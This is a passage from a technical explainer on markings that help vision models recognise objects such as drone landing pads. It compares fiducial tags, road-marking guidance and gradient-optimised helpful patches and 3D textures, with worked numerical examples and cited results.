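| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. The totals are similar, but the Accord did worse with high-visibility clothing and the Malibu did better. The Accord braked in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothing, and neither warned nor braked in its five with high-visibility clothing. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. If clothing made no difference and the Accord responded in three of the ten runs, all three would be ordinary-clothing runs about 8% of the time. The CR-V's failure to respond to any reflective outfit in the IIHS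 test makes chance less likely, though the two Hondas may not share the same system.

Neither study establishes why the clothing had these effects. Both recorded warnings, braking and speed, but not what the cars' software detected. A car that failed to brake may have missed the dummy, classified it as something else or recognised it too late. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test also had radar, so the results may not be due to the camera alone. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person.

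An employer should keep high-visibility clothing in any case, because human drivers need it. If the site's cameras must also detect workers, the employer should test the jackets with those cameras at night before assuming that brighter clothing helps.

### How software reads a coded tag

A coded tag avoids some of this uncertainty because its designers make the pattern and the reader together. An AprilTag has a black square border around a grid of black and white cells. Olson, in *AprilTag*, describes how the original software reads one:

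1. The software calculates how strongly, and in which direction, brightness changes at each pixel. It groups neighbouring pixels with similar values and fits a straight line to each group.
2. It searches for four lines that enclose a shape darker than its surroundings, allowing for gaps between them. The points where the lines cross are the corners. Each line uses many pixels, so the corners are accurate to a small fraction of a pixel.
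3. From the four corners, it calculates a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that converts any point on the flat tag into a point in the image.
4. It uses the matrix to locate each cell in the image and classifies the cell as black or white. The threshold varies across the tag, following the brightness of the known black and white parts of the border, so the software can still read a tag that lies partly in shadow.
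5. It compares the result with a list of valid codes. One set has 2,221 codes of 36 bits each, and any two differ in at least ten bits even if someone turns the tag sideways or upside down. The software can therefore correct up to four misread cells. If no code is close enough, it rejects the shape.

ArUco tags work in a similar way, although the usual detector starts by converting the picture to black and white and tracing outlines.

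The homography also gives the tag's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera, provided the software knows the tag's printed size and the camera's focal length. For a tag that faces the camera, the distance is:

d = f · S / w

Here f is the focal length in pixels, S is the actual width of the black square, and w is its width in the image. If f is 1,000 pixels and a 0.4-metre square appears 40 pixels wide, the tag is 10 metres away. If its centre is 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, the tag is 1 metre to the right. The software calculates the tilt from the distortion of the square, since the farther side looks shorter than the nearer one.

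### Distance, angle, blur and dirt

The same formula shows why tags fail at a distance. The black square of a 36-bit tag is eight cells wide. In the example, each cell is five pixels wide at 10 metres and one pixel wide at 50 metres. If the camera at 50 metres is also 60 degrees off centre, each cell shrinks to half a pixel in one direction, and neighbouring cells merge.

Blur has a similar effect. If the drone turns at 30 degrees per second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears by about five pixels. That is the width of a whole cell of the tag at 10 metres, and most of the width of the tag at 50 metres.

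Using a tag with fewer cells extends the detection range only a little, because the borders stay the same number of cells wide. Olson calculates that cutting the code from 36 bits to 16 increases the range by about 25%. Printing a larger tag is usually a better solution.

In *BlobBoards*, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) measured these limits with real cameras. They mounted markers 4, 6 and 12 centimetres wide on flat panels, photographed them from 1, 2 and 3 metres and turned the panels in steps of about 10 degrees. They compared AprilTag 3 and ArUco with their own marker, a BlobBoard, which has hundreds of soft dark dots arranged at random. A small neural network describes the surroundings of each dot, and the software matches these descriptions to the printed design. It then checks that the matches fit a single position of the board.

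| Measurement | AprilTag 3 | ArUco | BlobBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers detected, all sizes | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| Markers detected, 4 cm only | 69% | 45% | 78% |
| Detected with 10% of the marker covered | 11% | 23% | about 80% |
| Detected with 50% of the marker covered | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Poses with the angle wrong by more than 10 degrees | 124 | 152 | 33 |
| Time per image | 0.11 s | 0.04 s | 2.03 s |

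The square tags failed quickly when partly covered, because their detectors need the outline. The test was hard for them, since the simulated cover always crossed the border. AprilTag's result for small markers may also be somewhat low, because its search for squares ran at half resolution, a common way to save time that can miss small tags.

Most of the large angle errors have a geometric cause. When a flat tag is small in the image or faces the camera almost directly, a slight tilt one way puts its four corners in almost the same places as a slight tilt the other way. AprilTag made 3 of these errors at 1 metre and 94 at 3 metres. A drone that calculates its own position from the tag could calculate that it is on the wrong side of the pad. BlobBoards reduce the problem because hundreds of dots constrain the pose better than four corners, but they take much longer to detect. The two-second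 figure is for a 12-megapixel image with 30 boards on a graphics processor, while the tag detectors used an ordinary processor. A drone descending at 2 metres per second would cover 4 metres in two seconds.

The maximum viewing angle varies between systems. *STag* (2017) introduced a marker of the same name and tested it against other systems. ARToolKit+, an older system, could not detect tags at 70 degrees or more from face-on. ArUco performed well at steep angles, though STag did better at 80 degrees.

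During landing, a tag large enough to read from far away becomes too big for the image as the camera approaches. With the camera above, a 4-metre tag is 50 pixels wide from 80 metres, but below 4 metres it no longer fits in an image 1,000 pixels across. Some designs therefore place small tags inside large ones. *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2026) describes an earlier example, the Fractal Marker, in which each level has its own code. *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026) applies the idea to drone landing pads. Placing several tags side by side can also help when part of the marker is covered. The *quARtet Marker* (2026) has four tags, and its software calculates one pose from all the corners it detects, so it still works if it misses a tag.

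### Learned tag readers

A neural network can replace the fixed procedure for reading a tag without changing the printed tag, as in the drone landing system of Schroder and colleagues. DeepTag, for example, uses two networks. According to *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026), the first finds each tag and identifies its code, and the second locates the points needed for the pose. In tests reported in *DeepTag* (2021), the system read AprilTag and ArUco tags through stronger artificial noise and motion blur than the tags' original detectors could handle.

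*About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) notes that learned readers work better with blur, poor focus and changes in light, but need large numbers of labelled images. It proposes a way to label images of ArUco markers automatically. The designer also has to test a learned reader in any conditions missing from its training images, such as fog.

Other systems learn the marker's design as well as how to read it. *Ninja Codes* (2025) uses neural networks to create markers that blend into their surroundings. They may suit a shop or museum where a black-and-white square would look out of place, but only software trained for these markers can read them.

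All these tags help only if someone installs a reader, because a classifier trained on plain landing pads has not learned to associate an AprilTag with a landing pad. Salman and colleagues point out that an optimised pattern instead works through a model that is already trained.

### The comparison with QR codes

Salman and colleagues found that QR codes did far worse than their optimised patches on corrupted images. They made one QR code for each ImageNet class and pasted the matching code onto each test photograph. They then applied the ImageNet-C corruptions and read the codes with Pyzbar, a standard QR decoder that had worked better than the alternative they tried.

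This result is weak evidence against coded tags in general, because QR codes are poorly suited to the task. People usually hold the camera close to a QR code and line it up, whereas AprilTags are designed to be found at low resolution anywhere in a scene. In an image 224 pixels wide, a marker that covers 5% of the area is about 50 pixels across. The smallest standard QR code has 21 cells per side, so each cell would be about 2.4 pixels wide. A 36-bit AprilTag has ten cells per side, including its white edge, so each would be about five pixels wide. Its 2,221 codes are more than enough for 1,000 classes.

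The two systems also had different information. The decoder could use only the code, so a failed reading counted as a wrong answer. The classifier could use the patch and everything else in the photograph, and it often recognises the object with no patch at all. A working system would probably combine the two by accepting the decoder's answer when there is one and asking the classifier otherwise. Its accuracy would be:

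q + (1 − q) · a

Here q is the share of images in which the decoder reads the code correctly, and a is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. For example, if q were 30% and a were 42%, close to ResNet-50's average on corrupted images, the combined accuracy would be 59%. The real figure might be lower, since images the decoder can't read correctly are often difficult for the classifier too. A designer choosing a marking for a landing pad should therefore compare an optimised pattern with an AprilTag of the same size, and include the rest of the scene in the model's input in both cases.

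A decoder normally returns nothing when it cannot read a code, while a classifier always names some class. For a drone, failing to find a pad is often a safer mistake than a confident wrong answer, but accuracy alone doesn't measure this advantage of decoders.

### Road markings and signs

Road authorities have to serve human drivers and many different vision systems with the same markings. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US national manual on signs, signals and markings, includes driving automation systems among the intended users of these devices. The manual's advice for automated vehicles appears in state editions such as the California transport department's *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026).

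The Californian edition recommends lane and edge lines at least 6 inches wide. The normal width in Texas is 4 to 6 inches, according to the state's transport department, TxDOT. California also recommends evenly spaced broken lines, added contrast on pale road surfaces and the prompt removal of old markings at roadworks, since automated systems may follow them by mistake. Agencies should consider these measures but do not have to adopt them. The Texas edition, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), also makes its provisions optional.

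The width advice makes geometric sense because a wider line spans more pixels. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 4-inch line seen face-on from 40 metres away is about 2.5 pixels wide, and a 6-inch line is about 3.8. Caltrans says research supports some of these markings, but its chapter gives no detection rates, so an engineer cannot tell from it how many more lines a car would detect.

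Contrast may matter at least as much as width. After trials on and off the road, Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* concluded that contrast between the line and the road surface is critical for cameras to detect lanes. *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that markings designed for people may not work for machine vision in low light, in bad weather or when they are very reflective, so more reflective paint is not always better.

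Designers have less freedom with road signs. If a sign carries a machine-readable code, the rules in Caltrans require the code to be invisible to the human eye and forbid any apparent loss of legibility. An ordinary black-and-white tag on the face of a sign would break these rules, and a visible optimised pattern used as a code probably would too. An infrared code could comply, but it would help only cars with a suitable camera and reader.

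### Matching the marking to the situation

An optimised pattern is most useful when the model cannot be changed but the designer can compute its gradients or obtain a good substitute model. The pattern does not provide an error-checked code or a pose by itself, and people may find it odd or distracting. Where there is room, an object can have more than one kind of marking. A landing pad could have a tag in the middle for the final descent and an optimised pattern around it for detection from farther away, although each would have less space.

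| Situation | Marking to try first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The designer controls the software and needs an exact position from clear views | AprilTag or ArUco, with nested tags if the distance varies widely | Pixels per cell at the greatest distance and steepest angle |
| The designer controls the software, but blur or partial cover is common | A tag with a learned reader for blur; several tags or a BlobBoard for partial cover | Processing time, and performance in conditions missing from the training images |
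| The model is fixed and its gradients are available | Optimised pattern | Accuracy against the plain object, in ordinary and shifted conditions |
| Many unknown systems must recognise the object | Its standard appearance, with better contrast or lighting | Several different systems, by day and by night |
| People must recognise the object too | The colours, shapes and text that people need, with any other marking in the remaining space | Legibility for people as well as the model's accuracy |

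## Optimising a patch for a known model

A model is known if the designer can compute its gradients, which in practice requires a copy of the network and its weights. The designer can use these gradients to improve a patch, a flat pattern that covers part of the object, in many small steps.

### The objective

A patch has to lower the loss on average over many possible images of the object. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this approach, called expectation over transformation, to make objects that a model gets wrong from many angles. The average covers random positions, angles, sizes and scenes. For a helpful patch, the problem is:

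minimise E[ L(f(A(θ, x, t)), c) ] over θ

Here θ is the patch, c the object's class, x a random image of that class and t a random placement. A(θ, x, t) is the image with the patch pasted on, and f and L are the model and the loss, as before. E is the average over all the random draws. The algorithm can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates it from one batch of images at a time.

Brown, Mané and colleagues had used a similar formula for an attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised their patch on images of every kind to raise the probability of a wrong class, such as "toaster". Salman and colleagues optimised each patch only on images of its own class, which affects what happens when a patch is on the wrong object.

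### The algorithm step by step

The pseudocode in the preprint by Salman and colleagues comes down to seven steps:

1. Create a patch θ of n × n pixels, each with three colour values, and fill it with random numbers.
2. Draw a batch of labelled training images and keep those that show the target class.
3. Choose a random affine transformation T, which rotates, scales and shifts the patch.
4. Paste the transformed patch onto the image. With a mask M that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the new image is x · (1 − T(M)) + T(θ) · T(M).
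5. Run the model on the new image and compute the loss for the correct class.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's own pixels, and update the patch: θ ← θ − η · sign(gradient).
7. Repeat until the loss stops falling or a fixed number of rounds is over.

The sixth step works because the software can trace each image pixel back to the patch pixels that produced it. If the patch is shrunk to half its original width and height, each image pixel blends about four patch pixels, and its gradient spreads back over those four. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η, the learning rate.

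The pseudocode builds the mask by marking every patch value above zero, so a value that reaches zero, which is black, would become transparent. Building the mask from the patch's outline avoids this. The pseudocode also sets no limits on the colour values, but a printer can't produce a colour darker than black or brighter than white paper. The usual solution is to move any value outside 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit after each step.

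### One update in numbers

The four-pixel classifier from the first section can illustrate one update. Its weights are 4, −3, −2 and 1, and it subtracts 0.7 from the weighted sum. The plain pad, with pixel values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, scored 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, a and b, both starting at 0.5. It can cover image pixels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, and the batch contains one image for each position. The gradient for a patch pixel is −(1 − p) times the weight of the image pixel it covers, where p is the probability of "pad". The learning rate is 0.1.

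| Position of the patch | Score before | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2 | −1.5 | −3.27 | 2.45 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Pixels 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | 1.1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.50 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The average gradient is negative for pixel a and positive for pixel b, so the update raises a to 0.6 and lowers b to 0.4. The average loss falls from 0.85 to 0.71, although the loss rises slightly in two of the three positions. An update based on the last position alone would have lowered a and raised b. The first position has the most influence because the factor 1 − p is largest where the model gives the right answer the lowest probability.

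At first the patch does more harm than good, because it covers part of the pad's marking. After five updates a is 0.6 and b is 0, and the scores in the three positions are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4, all now higher than the plain pad's 0.3.

### Learning rate, size and placement

During those five updates, the value of a alternates between 0.6 and 0.7 because a step of fixed length overshoots the best value. A smaller learning rate would get closer but take longer. The choice may not matter much in practice, since Salman and colleagues found very similar results with rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They used 0.1 and ran 30 passes through the training data in batches of 512 images, but the patches stopped improving within the first ten passes. Their settings also include momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The pseudocode omits it, so the released code is a better guide for repeating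 the work.

Accuracy rose with each increase in patch size. The ImageNet patches were 25, 50, 100 and 150 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, so they covered about 1%, 5%, 20% and 45% of the image. These percentages can mislead a designer, because ImageNet photographs usually show the object close up. A landing pad 80 pixels wide in a 640 × 640 pixel image fills only 1.6% of the image, so even a patch that covered the whole pad would be closest to the smallest size tested. A designer should therefore set the patch's size as a share of the object and optimise it at the pixel sizes expected in use.

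Salman and colleagues let their patches land anywhere in the image. They would have preferred to keep them on the object, but most classification datasets don't record where the object is. Detection datasets mark each object with a box. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) placed a patch at the centre of each box and limited it to a quarter of the box's area. They started with a 16 × 16 pixel patch and rescaled it to half the box's shorter side (supplementary material). Patches placed elsewhere in the box still helped.

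The patch on a real landing pad always has the same position relative to the pad, so its designer should fix it there during optimisation and vary the view of the whole pad. Rotation, scaling and shifting are not enough to simulate these views, since they never flatten the patch as a low camera angle does. The range of angles matters too. Brown and colleagues printed one of their attack patches for readers to try and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

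### Training images and expected corruption

The training images determine the range of backgrounds used to optimise the patch. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the first ten passes covered roughly 13,000 combinations of image and placement for each patch. A few dozen photographs of one pad provide much less variety, and a 50 × 50 patch has 7,500 adjustable values, enough to fit the peculiarities of those photographs. The designer should hold out some photographs, preferably from a different roof, and check that the loss falls on them too.

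If the drone will often fly in fog, the designer can add simulated fog to each image after pasting on the patch. Salman and colleagues didn't test this but suggested it for when the designer can specify the expected shift. Si and colleagues optimised one set of patches with frost added to the images and another with no corruption. The patches were for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and covered seven kinds of object, including people, bottles and chairs. Average precision is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or draws inaccurate boxes. Average recall reflects only how many objects the detector finds and how accurately it draws their boxes.

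| Measurement on frosted images | No patch | Patch optimised with frost | No patch | Patch optimised without corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 14.0 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Average recall | 27.0 | 41.1 | 26.6 | 37.9 |

Including frost in training raised the gain in average precision from 3.5 points to 8.0 and the gain in recall from 11.3 to 14.1. The benefit varied by object. In Si and colleagues' supplementary material, the frost-trained patch raised average precision for laptops by 15.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the other patch, but for chairs the gains were 8.7 and 8.3.

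The comparison is not exact, because the detector's average precision for people without a patch was 33.4 in one test and 26.2 in the other, so the two tests probably used different images or settings. The supplement's tables also give almost identical figures for cups and people under fog, contrast and brightness, which looks like a copying error. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a patch optimised in frost can avoid details that frost hides.

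A patch optimised with one corruption may suit only that corruption. A reasonable compromise for the landing pad is to draw the visibility at random for each image, from 50 metres to clear air. The fog formula from the first section is easy to add to the algorithm, because fog multiplies the patch's brightness by T and adds a constant, so the gradient can pass through it.

### Results on ImageNet and ImageNet-C

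Salman and colleagues optimised one patch per class for classifiers already trained on ImageNet. They then pasted each patch onto validation images of its class, at random positions, sizes and angles, and ran the unchanged classifiers on these images.

They report that a patch one twentieth the size of the image raised accuracy on clean images by 26.3%. The text names ResNet-50 as the model, which normally gets about 76% of these images right, so a rise of 26.3 percentage points would take it above 100%. The figure could be a relative increase, which would bring ResNet-50 to about 96%. It could also be a rise in percentage points for the smaller ResNet-18, the model in the preprint's detailed ImageNet charts. ResNet-18's usual accuracy is about 70%, so it would also reach about 96%. On either reading, the patch removed more than four-fifths of the errors.

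For the corrupted images, the team used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at five strengths each. They applied the corruption after the patch, so blur and noise damaged the patch as much as the rest of the picture. ImageNet-C contains only images that are already corrupted, so the team had to rewrite all 15 corruptions as software to add the patch first. Models' accuracy on the rewritten corruptions was within 1% of their accuracy on the originals. The team trained neither the patches nor the classifier on these corruptions, apart from the ordinary variation that developers add to training images.

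A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points across the corruptions. If the model was ResNet-50, which averages about 42% on corrupted images, its accuracy with the patch would be about 73%, close to its accuracy on clean images without a patch. ResNet-18's would be somewhat lower.

In these tests, the patch always faced the camera, and the photographs came from ImageNet, with its typical angles and backgrounds. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a patch would work on a landing pad seen from a new direction.

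### Ordinary images and noise as patches

Some of the gain might come simply from adding more evidence of the correct class to the image, so Salman and colleagues also tested ordinary images as patches. For each class, they found the training image on which ResNet-18 had the lowest loss and pasted a small copy of it onto the test images, again with random placement and corruption. A randomly chosen training image of the class did strictly worse. Picking the lowest-loss image is a crude kind of optimisation that searches about 1,300 candidates per class, whereas the gradient method can adjust every pixel.

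Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison for attacks. As a control, they pasted a photograph of a real toaster into other pictures at the same sizes as their optimised patch. The photograph was far less effective than the patch at making classifiers label the pictures "toaster".

For the third alternative, Salman and colleagues gave each class a fixed pattern of random noise and trained a new classifier on images that carried these patterns. It did worse on every corruption than the original classifier did with optimised patches. This suggests that it's better to fit the pattern to the model than to teach the model an arbitrary pattern. However, random noise is a weak choice of arbitrary pattern, because blur removes fine detail first. Large coloured shapes might have done better.

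### Whether the model reads the patch or the object

Every image in the accuracy tests carried the patch for its correct class, so whoever added the patch had to know that class. The main objection to these results is that the model may be identifying the class from the patch, and may be no better than before at recognising the object.

The random placement supports this objection. A patch on the sky beside an aeroplane can't make the aeroplane's shape clearer, and a patch on the aeroplane hides part of it, yet accuracy rose a great deal. In a blog post, Salman and colleagues themselves compare the patterns to fingerprints that help the model detect a particular class.

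A patch can also work with no object of its class in view. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed toaster patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that, because each training image has only one correct label, classifiers learn to detect the most conspicuous item, and that an optimised patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

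A pattern shared by all classes carries no information about an image's label, so it is a useful comparison for class-specific patches. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, optimised one such pattern for each of 12 image collections. They added the pattern, a frame 30 pixels wide, to the edges of every image before giving it to CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, but most of the gain came from unfamiliar kinds of image, such as satellite pictures and house numbers. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on photographs of pets and food, which are the most similar to ImageNet's. This suggests that a patch needs class-specific information to produce gains as large as those on ImageNet, though the evidence is indirect because the model and tasks were different.

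Salman and colleagues also have evidence that the model doesn't rely on the patch alone. They put the wrong patch on each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. ResNet-50 predicted the image's class 60.3% of the time and the patch's class 31.2% of the time. When the patch and the image matched, it was right 98.93% of the time. They attribute the difference from Brown and colleagues' result to the training images. A helpful patch is optimised only on images of its own class, so it isn't trained to override a different object.

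A ResNet-50 usually gets about 95% of plain CIFAR-10 images right, so the conflicting patches still lowered its accuracy by roughly a third. Such patches may do more harm in poor conditions. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), attack patches succeeded more often on images with added noise. Their success rate against ViT-B/16, a transformer, rose from 0.71% to 5.70%. A test of conflicting patches for a drone should therefore include fog and sensor noise.

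### When stating the label is useful

A designer who knows what an object is may want a patch that encodes its label. For example, a patch on a landing pad is sufficient if it makes a drone's classifier recognise the pad as a landing pad. An AprilTag serves much the same purpose, but a classifier, unlike a tag reader, can still use the rest of the pad if the patch fails.

The approach fails when the label isn't known before printing. A factory can put a "bracket" patch on every bracket, but it can't reserve a "cracked bracket" patch for the ones that will crack, because nobody knows in advance which those are. The "bracket" patch might even make cracks harder to detect if it made the model less likely to report them.

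A patch can also cause errors when it is separated from its object. If a worker hangs a patched jacket on a fence, a vision model may detect a person there. Someone could also print a copy of the landing pad's patch and lay it on a different roof. To test for this, the designer can photograph four scenes under the same conditions: the plain pad, the pad with its patch, the patch on a blank board and the patch on some other object. If the model often classifies the last two as a landing pad, the patch needs more work.

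One remedy is to include such cases in the optimisation. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) optimised a separate whole-image pattern for each class and found that adding a pattern to an image of another class could shift the model's prediction towards the pattern's class. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a chosen answer, and adds a term to the loss that penalises it. The designer of a landing pad could likewise paste the patch onto pictures of bare roofs and vehicles, and raise the loss whenever the model answers "landing pad". The patch may then improve recognition of the real pad somewhat less, because the penalty suppresses part of the signal that made it effective.

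### Changing the whole image

Changing every pixel helps a model much more than adding a patch, but it's rarely possible. *Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) computed a separate change for each test image by repeatedly moving all its pixels against the sign of the gradient. In the weak version, no pixel changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. The strong version allowed changes so large that people could no longer recognise the picture. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

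| Model | Original images | Weak change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 100.0% | 77.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 100.0% | 87.62% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100.0% | 91.53% |

The weak change corrected every error, but the method needs both the finished image and the right answer, and a drone that already had the answer would not need to recognise the pad. The 100% result is therefore an upper limit on what changing pixels can achieve with these models, and is little evidence of what a printed surface can do. After the strong change, the model was usually right about pictures that no longer showed anything recognisable, so this test separated the model's answer from the object more than the patch tests did.

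Kim and colleagues also looked for a single change that would help many images at once, which is closer to the designer's problem. This was difficult with an ordinary model because the change has to leave every image inside its own class, and the classes lie in different directions. An attack is easier because many directions will push an image out of its correct class. Kim and colleagues got better results by retraining the model on specially modified images, but a designer with a fixed model can't do that.

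A class-specific patch avoids much of this difficulty because all the images it is optimised for have the same correct label. However, it has to work at many positions while covering only a small area, and the designer must know what object it will be attached to.

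## Optimising the surface of a three-dimensional object

A printed patch helps only while the camera can see it. Suppose a factory sticks a patch on one side of a box. When the camera views the patch at an angle a from face-on, the patch's width in the image is cos a times its face-on width. At 60 degrees the patch is half as wide, and at 80 degrees it is 17% as wide. Beyond 90 degrees the box hides it. A camera that circles the box therefore sees the patch at half its width or more from only a third of all directions. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot policies, found that this distortion makes flat patches lose their effect as the camera moves.

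A texture wraps around the whole object, so some of it is visible from any viewpoint. *Beyond the Patch* optimised a texture that kept its effect as the camera's viewpoint changed. That texture was designed for an attack, but one designed to help a vision model would also be visible from any viewpoint.

To optimise a texture, the designer needs images of the object from many angles. The designer can produce them with a renderer, software that draws a 3D scene as a camera would see it. The renderer can also show a flat landing pad from a low angle.

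### Meshes, UV maps and renderers

A mesh is a 3D model made of triangles joined at their corners. A UV map gives each corner a position (u, v) in a flat image called the texture, much as unfolding a cardboard box lays its sides out flat. Both coordinates run from 0 to 1. For a point inside a triangle, the renderer averages the three corners' coordinates, giving more weight to nearer corners. For example, if the corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the point is at (0.5, 0.3). In a texture of 200 × 200 cells, that is 100 cells across and 60 cells down.

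Some researchers skip the UV map and give each triangle its own colour, as *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) describes. This is simpler, but the pattern cannot have detail smaller than a triangle.

The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes two main kinds of rendering. Rasterisation projects the mesh's triangles onto the image and keeps the nearest one at each pixel. Ray tracing follows rays from the camera into the scene and calculates how much light comes back from the surfaces they hit. With either method, a pixel's colour depends on the lighting as well as the texture.

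### The texture algorithm

The aim is the same as for a patch: to lower the model's average loss over many random images. The patch algorithm needs labelled photographs of the object's class. The texture algorithm of Salman and colleagues needs only a mesh of the object, a set of background pictures and the trained model. It works as follows:

1. Create a texture of n × n cells and fill it with random colours. The team used 200 × 200 cells, which gives 120,000 adjustable values.
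2. Create a coordinate texture of the same size, in which each cell's colour records its own row and column. The red value holds the row and the green value holds the column.
3. Draw a random background and a random position and orientation for the object.
4. Render the object with the colour texture and lay it over the background. This is the realistic image.
5. Render the object again in the same pose with the coordinate texture. Each pixel on the object now holds the row and column of the texture cell it shows.
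6. Build an approximate image by copying the colour of the matching cell into each of the object's pixels. The other pixels show the background.
7. Run the model on the realistic image and compute the loss, but calculate the gradient as if the model had received the approximate image.
8. Move each texture value by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, then return to the third step.

The coordinate rendering must have no lighting, because shading would change the recorded rows and columns. Mitsuba, the renderer the team used, can output the coordinates directly.

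The seventh step takes one line of code:

x = x_a − detach(x_a) + x_r

Here x_a is the approximate image and x_r is the realistic one. The detach function returns its input unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. The first two terms cancel, so the model receives exactly x_r. The software also treats x_r as a constant, because it can't trace the calculation through the renderer. The gradient therefore passes only through the first x_a, where each pixel is a copy of one texture cell.

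Salman and colleagues tested their released code on one machine with eight graphics cards and another with two. Users who don't have ImageNet can use plain colours as backgrounds, though the results may differ from the published ones.

### Tracing one pixel back to the texture

The four-pixel classifier from the first section can illustrate this. Its weights are 4, −3, −2 and 1, and it subtracts 0.7 from the weighted sum. Suppose it has to recognise a box whose texture has four cells, A to D, all with a brightness of 0.5. In one view, the first pixel shows the background, which has the same brightness. The other three show cells A, B and C, and cell D is on the far side. Cell C is in shadow and gets half as much light, so its pixel has a brightness of 0.25.

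The score is 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.25 − 0.7 = −0.95, which gives "box" a probability of 28%. The gradient for each pixel is −(1 − 0.28) times its weight.

| Pixel | What it shows | Brightness | Gradient for the pixel | Approximate gradient for the cell | Exact gradient for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background | 0.5 | −2.88 | none | none |
| 2 | Cell A | 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 3 | Cell B | 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
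| 4 | Cell C, in shadow | 0.25 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.36 |

The fourth pixel has a gradient of −0.72, so making it brighter would lower the loss. The coordinate rendering shows that this pixel came from cell C, so the software passes the whole gradient to that cell. If two pixels had shown cell C, the cell would have received the sum of their gradients. The background has the largest gradient, but the designer can't change the background. Cell D receives no gradient until another pose brings it into view.

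With a step of 0.1, cells A and B fall to 0.4 and cell C rises to 0.6. In the next rendering, the shadowed pixel has a brightness of 0.3, the score is −0.4 and the probability of "box" is 40%.

### What the approximation leaves out

The last two columns differ for cell C because the approximation leaves out lighting. Raising cell C by 0.1 brightens its pixel by only 0.05, so the exact gradient is half the approximate one. This does not change the update for a single image, which uses only the gradient's sign, but it can change the update when the designer averages gradients over several images. If cell C had a gradient of +0.5 in a second, fully lit view, the exact average would be +0.07 and the approximate one −0.11, so the algorithm would brighten the cell when it should darken it.

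Glare is harder to handle. Where a highlight turns a pixel pure white, the texture underneath has no effect on the pixel's colour, but the approximation still passes back the full gradient.

Distance causes a different error. A texture of 200 × 200 cells on a 4-metre landing pad has cells 2 centimetres wide. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers about one cell from 20 metres, but 16 cells from 80 metres. A good renderer blends the 16 colours, while the approximation sends the gradient to just one of the cells. If the drone must find the pad from 80 metres, a texture of 50 × 50 cells would better match the camera's resolution.

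None of these errors affects the loss, because the model always receives the realistic image. The designer can therefore see whether the texture is improving, even if some steps make it worse.

Differentiable renderers avoid most of the problem by calculating how each pixel changes with the texture, including the effect of the light. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* lists several. Nvdiffrast and PyTorch3D use rasterisation and run efficiently on graphics processors. Recent versions of Mitsuba can calculate gradients through the full path of the light, including its bounces off other surfaces.

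More realistic rendering takes longer. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) reports that PyTorch3D rendered a simple image of a sphere in 3.9 milliseconds, while Mitsuba's ray tracer took 29.1 milliseconds for the same image. At those speeds, 100,000 images would take about 6.5 minutes with PyTorch3D and 49 minutes with Mitsuba. Complex scenes take longer to render, and running the vision model on each image adds more time.

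### Recognising objects in a simulated city

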